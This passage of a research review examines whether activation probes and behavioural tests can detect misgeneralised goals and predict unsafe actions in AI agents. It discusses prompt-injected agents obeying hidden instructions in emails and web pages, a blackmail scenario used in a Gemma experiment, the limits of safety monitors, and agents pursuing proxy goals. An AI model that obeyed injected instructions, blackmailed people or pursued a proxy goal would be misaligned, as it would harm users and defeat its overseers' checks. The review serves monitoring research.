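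The first method used a direction that separated a fine-tuned Qwen model from the original with an AUROC of 1.000. The score along that direction never crossed the alarm threshold in 342 cases where the model continued an unsafe response that someone had started for it. On Llama, probes could identify the subject area of a prompt almost perfectly (0.999), but the best probe for future behaviour reached 0.801 and was only 5.1 percentage points more accurate than always guessing the more common outcome. Training on one subject area and testing on another gave no gain in five of six pairings.

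An experiment with a blackmail scenario used directions for emotions in Gemma's activations. Two prompts that were identical up to a certain point gave indistinguishable activations before that point, so no monitor could have predicted a difference that only later text created. The results of steering along directions for unrelated topics, such as cats and weather, also weakened the case that the emotion directions had a special effect.

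*Exposure Is Not Commitment* (Sinha, 2026) offers a possible explanation for such failures. It studies agents that read emails and web pages in which an attacker may have hidden instructions. Exposure means reading such instructions, and commitment means going on to obey them. Monitors usually learn to separate unsafe runs from all others, many of which contain no attack. A probe can therefore do well by detecting the attack, a confounder, rather than whether the agent obeys it.

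| Probe on Qwen2.5-7B | What it had to separate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on unsafe runs against all others | Attacked but safe runs from clean ones | 1.000 |
| Same probe | Unsafe runs from attacked but safe ones, before the action | 0.672 |
| Trained only on attacked runs | Unsafe runs from attacked but safe ones, before the action | 0.853 |
| Word-based classifier with no activations | Same | 0.855 |

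Only the attacked but safe runs distinguish reading an instruction from obeying it, so they serve the same purpose as the separating levels in CoinRun. With suitable training data, the probe could predict an unsafe action up to two steps ahead. But a classifier that saw only the words did just as well, so the probe's score is not evidence that it had found an intention the words didn't reveal. When Sinha kept all runs of the same task in the same part of the split, the probe scored 0.795 and the word classifier 0.780. Sinha did not re-run the experiments of Fomin and colleagues, so faulty training data are only one possible explanation for their results.

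### Can anyone read a goal from a network's internals?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that the whole project rests on a mistake. In their view, a measure of goal-directedness describes how well a modelling framework fits a system, not an objective property of the system. One of their arguments is that we can always draw finer distinctions between goals. A mouse that heads for cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. Another is that different systems, or different parts of one system, can implement the same goal in very different ways. They also argue that a goal lies partly in the outside world. A mouse may be searching for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow.

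Their experiment tests whether a classifier can detect goals in a network's weights. They trained up to 1,000 linear networks on one of two simple tasks, then used a classifier to predict from the raw weights which task each network had learned. Given enough examples, linear and nonlinear classifiers both performed at chance.

The result has little bearing on activation probes. A network with two linear layers computes W₂W₁x, and for any invertible matrix A the weights W₂A⁻¹ and AW₁ give the same outputs. Networks that compute the same function can therefore have very different weights, and a classifier that reads raw weights has to give them the same label. Comparing the networks' outputs on a few inputs would probably have identified the tasks easily. A probe also reads a single network with fixed weights, so it doesn't matter if another network stores the concept differently.

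Some networks seem to contain readable goals. Mini and colleagues could redirect their mouse by changing activations that track the cheese. These edits worked less well than moving the cheese itself, which suggests that the researchers had not found every relevant circuit. Marton (*Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent*, 2026) trained an agent whose policy is a decision tree, read a misgeneralised goal from the tree's rules, and confirmed it on levels with the goal and hazards moved. This example counts against the claim that goals can never be read from internals, although large neural networks have no such rules to read.

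The granularity argument is harder to answer. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line and then let it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time, so "yellow thing" describes its goal better than "line". Further tests could distinguish yellow things from bright things, and there would always be another distinction to test. In practice, researchers need to settle only those that could matter where the agent will be used. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that attributing goals can be a useful heuristic, and they recommend watching agents in realistic simulations.

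### Testing goals through behaviour

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines separating levels, which it calls "distinguishing" levels. The true goal is what the designers want, and the proxy is what the agent might pursue instead. In an ordinary level, every best way of pursuing the proxy is also a best way of pursuing the true goal. In a separating level, at least one best way of pursuing the proxy loses more than some amount C of the true reward.

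They use this definition to show how an agent can come out of training with the wrong goal. Rewards are scaled so that no level is worth more than 1, and α is the share of training levels that are separating. An agent that pursues the proxy loses nothing on ordinary levels and at most 1 on separating ones, so its average loss in training is at most α. If training stops once the agent is within ε of the best possible score, and α is no larger than ε, training can end with this agent. If a share β of the levels it meets later are separating, its average loss across all later levels can exceed βC. With α = 1%, ε = 2%, β = 90% and C = 0.5, an agent that scores nearly perfectly in training could lose more than 45% of the maximum reward afterwards.

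In three small maze games, ordinary training needed about 1% separating levels in one game and 10% in the other two before agents learned the right goal. Choosing training levels with high regret, which is the best possible score minus the agent's score, worked better. An agent that ignores the cheese has high regret wherever the cheese is away from the corner, so the method finds separating levels without anyone guessing the proxy. However, it can find only levels that its generator or editor can produce, and it needs a good estimate of the best possible score. In a game with keys and chests, one version estimated this score from the agent's own attempts and did worse than ordinary training.

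Instead of testing a single suspected proxy, Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured what agents prefer across many objects. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross. Most of the agents then went through a second stage with another object. The researchers put each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects and 100 runs per pair, and gave every object a score such that

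P(agent chooses A over B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

The scores predicted the more popular object in 89.73% of held-out pairs, so the agents had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between in training. Shape usually mattered more than colour, and preferences from the first stage often persisted through the second.

Colour mattered more than shape for the agent that had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, perhaps because a thin line is a less distinctive shape than a cross. It is risky to assume in advance which feature an agent will follow. Brown and Young used one kind of network, one kind of maze and one random seed per agent, so their ranking of features may not carry over to other agents.

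Behavioural tests can show what an agent pursues, but not whether it ignores an object because it misperceives the object or because it prefers something else.

### A procedure for a suspected wrong goal

Probe errors can help with that last question once separating levels exist. For the CoinRun agent, a researcher could proceed as follows:

1. List what coincided with the coin in training, such as the end of the level, the wall and the direction "right". Build levels that separate the coin from each of these, and some that separate them from one another, like the level with the permeable wall. A search for high-regret levels may turn up proxies that nobody listed.
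2. Check that the agent is able to reach the coin in these levels. If it gets stuck on the way, the problem is a lack of skill. An agent briefly retrained to fetch coins can provide the comparison.
3. Run the original agent and compare its success with the invisible-coin baseline.
4. Train a coin probe on half of the separating levels, with the coin's position independent of everything on the list, and compute residuals on the other half. Compare the score with what a simple classifier gets from the agent's input.
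5. Check whether the agent skips the coins that the probe misses more often than the coins that the probe finds.
6. Change the activations that represent the coin's position and see whether the agent changes course.

The fourth and fifth steps separate the two faults:

| Coin probe on separating levels | Agent | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Finds the coin | Takes it | No sign of a wrong goal |
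| Finds the coin | Runs past | It pursues something else |
| Misses the coin in certain places | Runs past in those places | Its concept of a coin may be malformed |
| Misses the coin | Takes it | The probe is faulty or reads the wrong layer |

Real agents will often show a mixture of malformed concepts and misgeneralised goals. Suppose the agent skips the coin in 150 of 200 separating levels, and the probe misses the coin in 40. The agent skips all 40 of those coins, which suggests that a malformed concept explains some of the skipping, but it also skips 110 of the 160 coins that the probe finds, or 69%. If a better concept of a coin made the agent treat the 40 like the rest, it would still skip about 69% of all coins instead of 75%, so most of the skipping would come from what it pursues.
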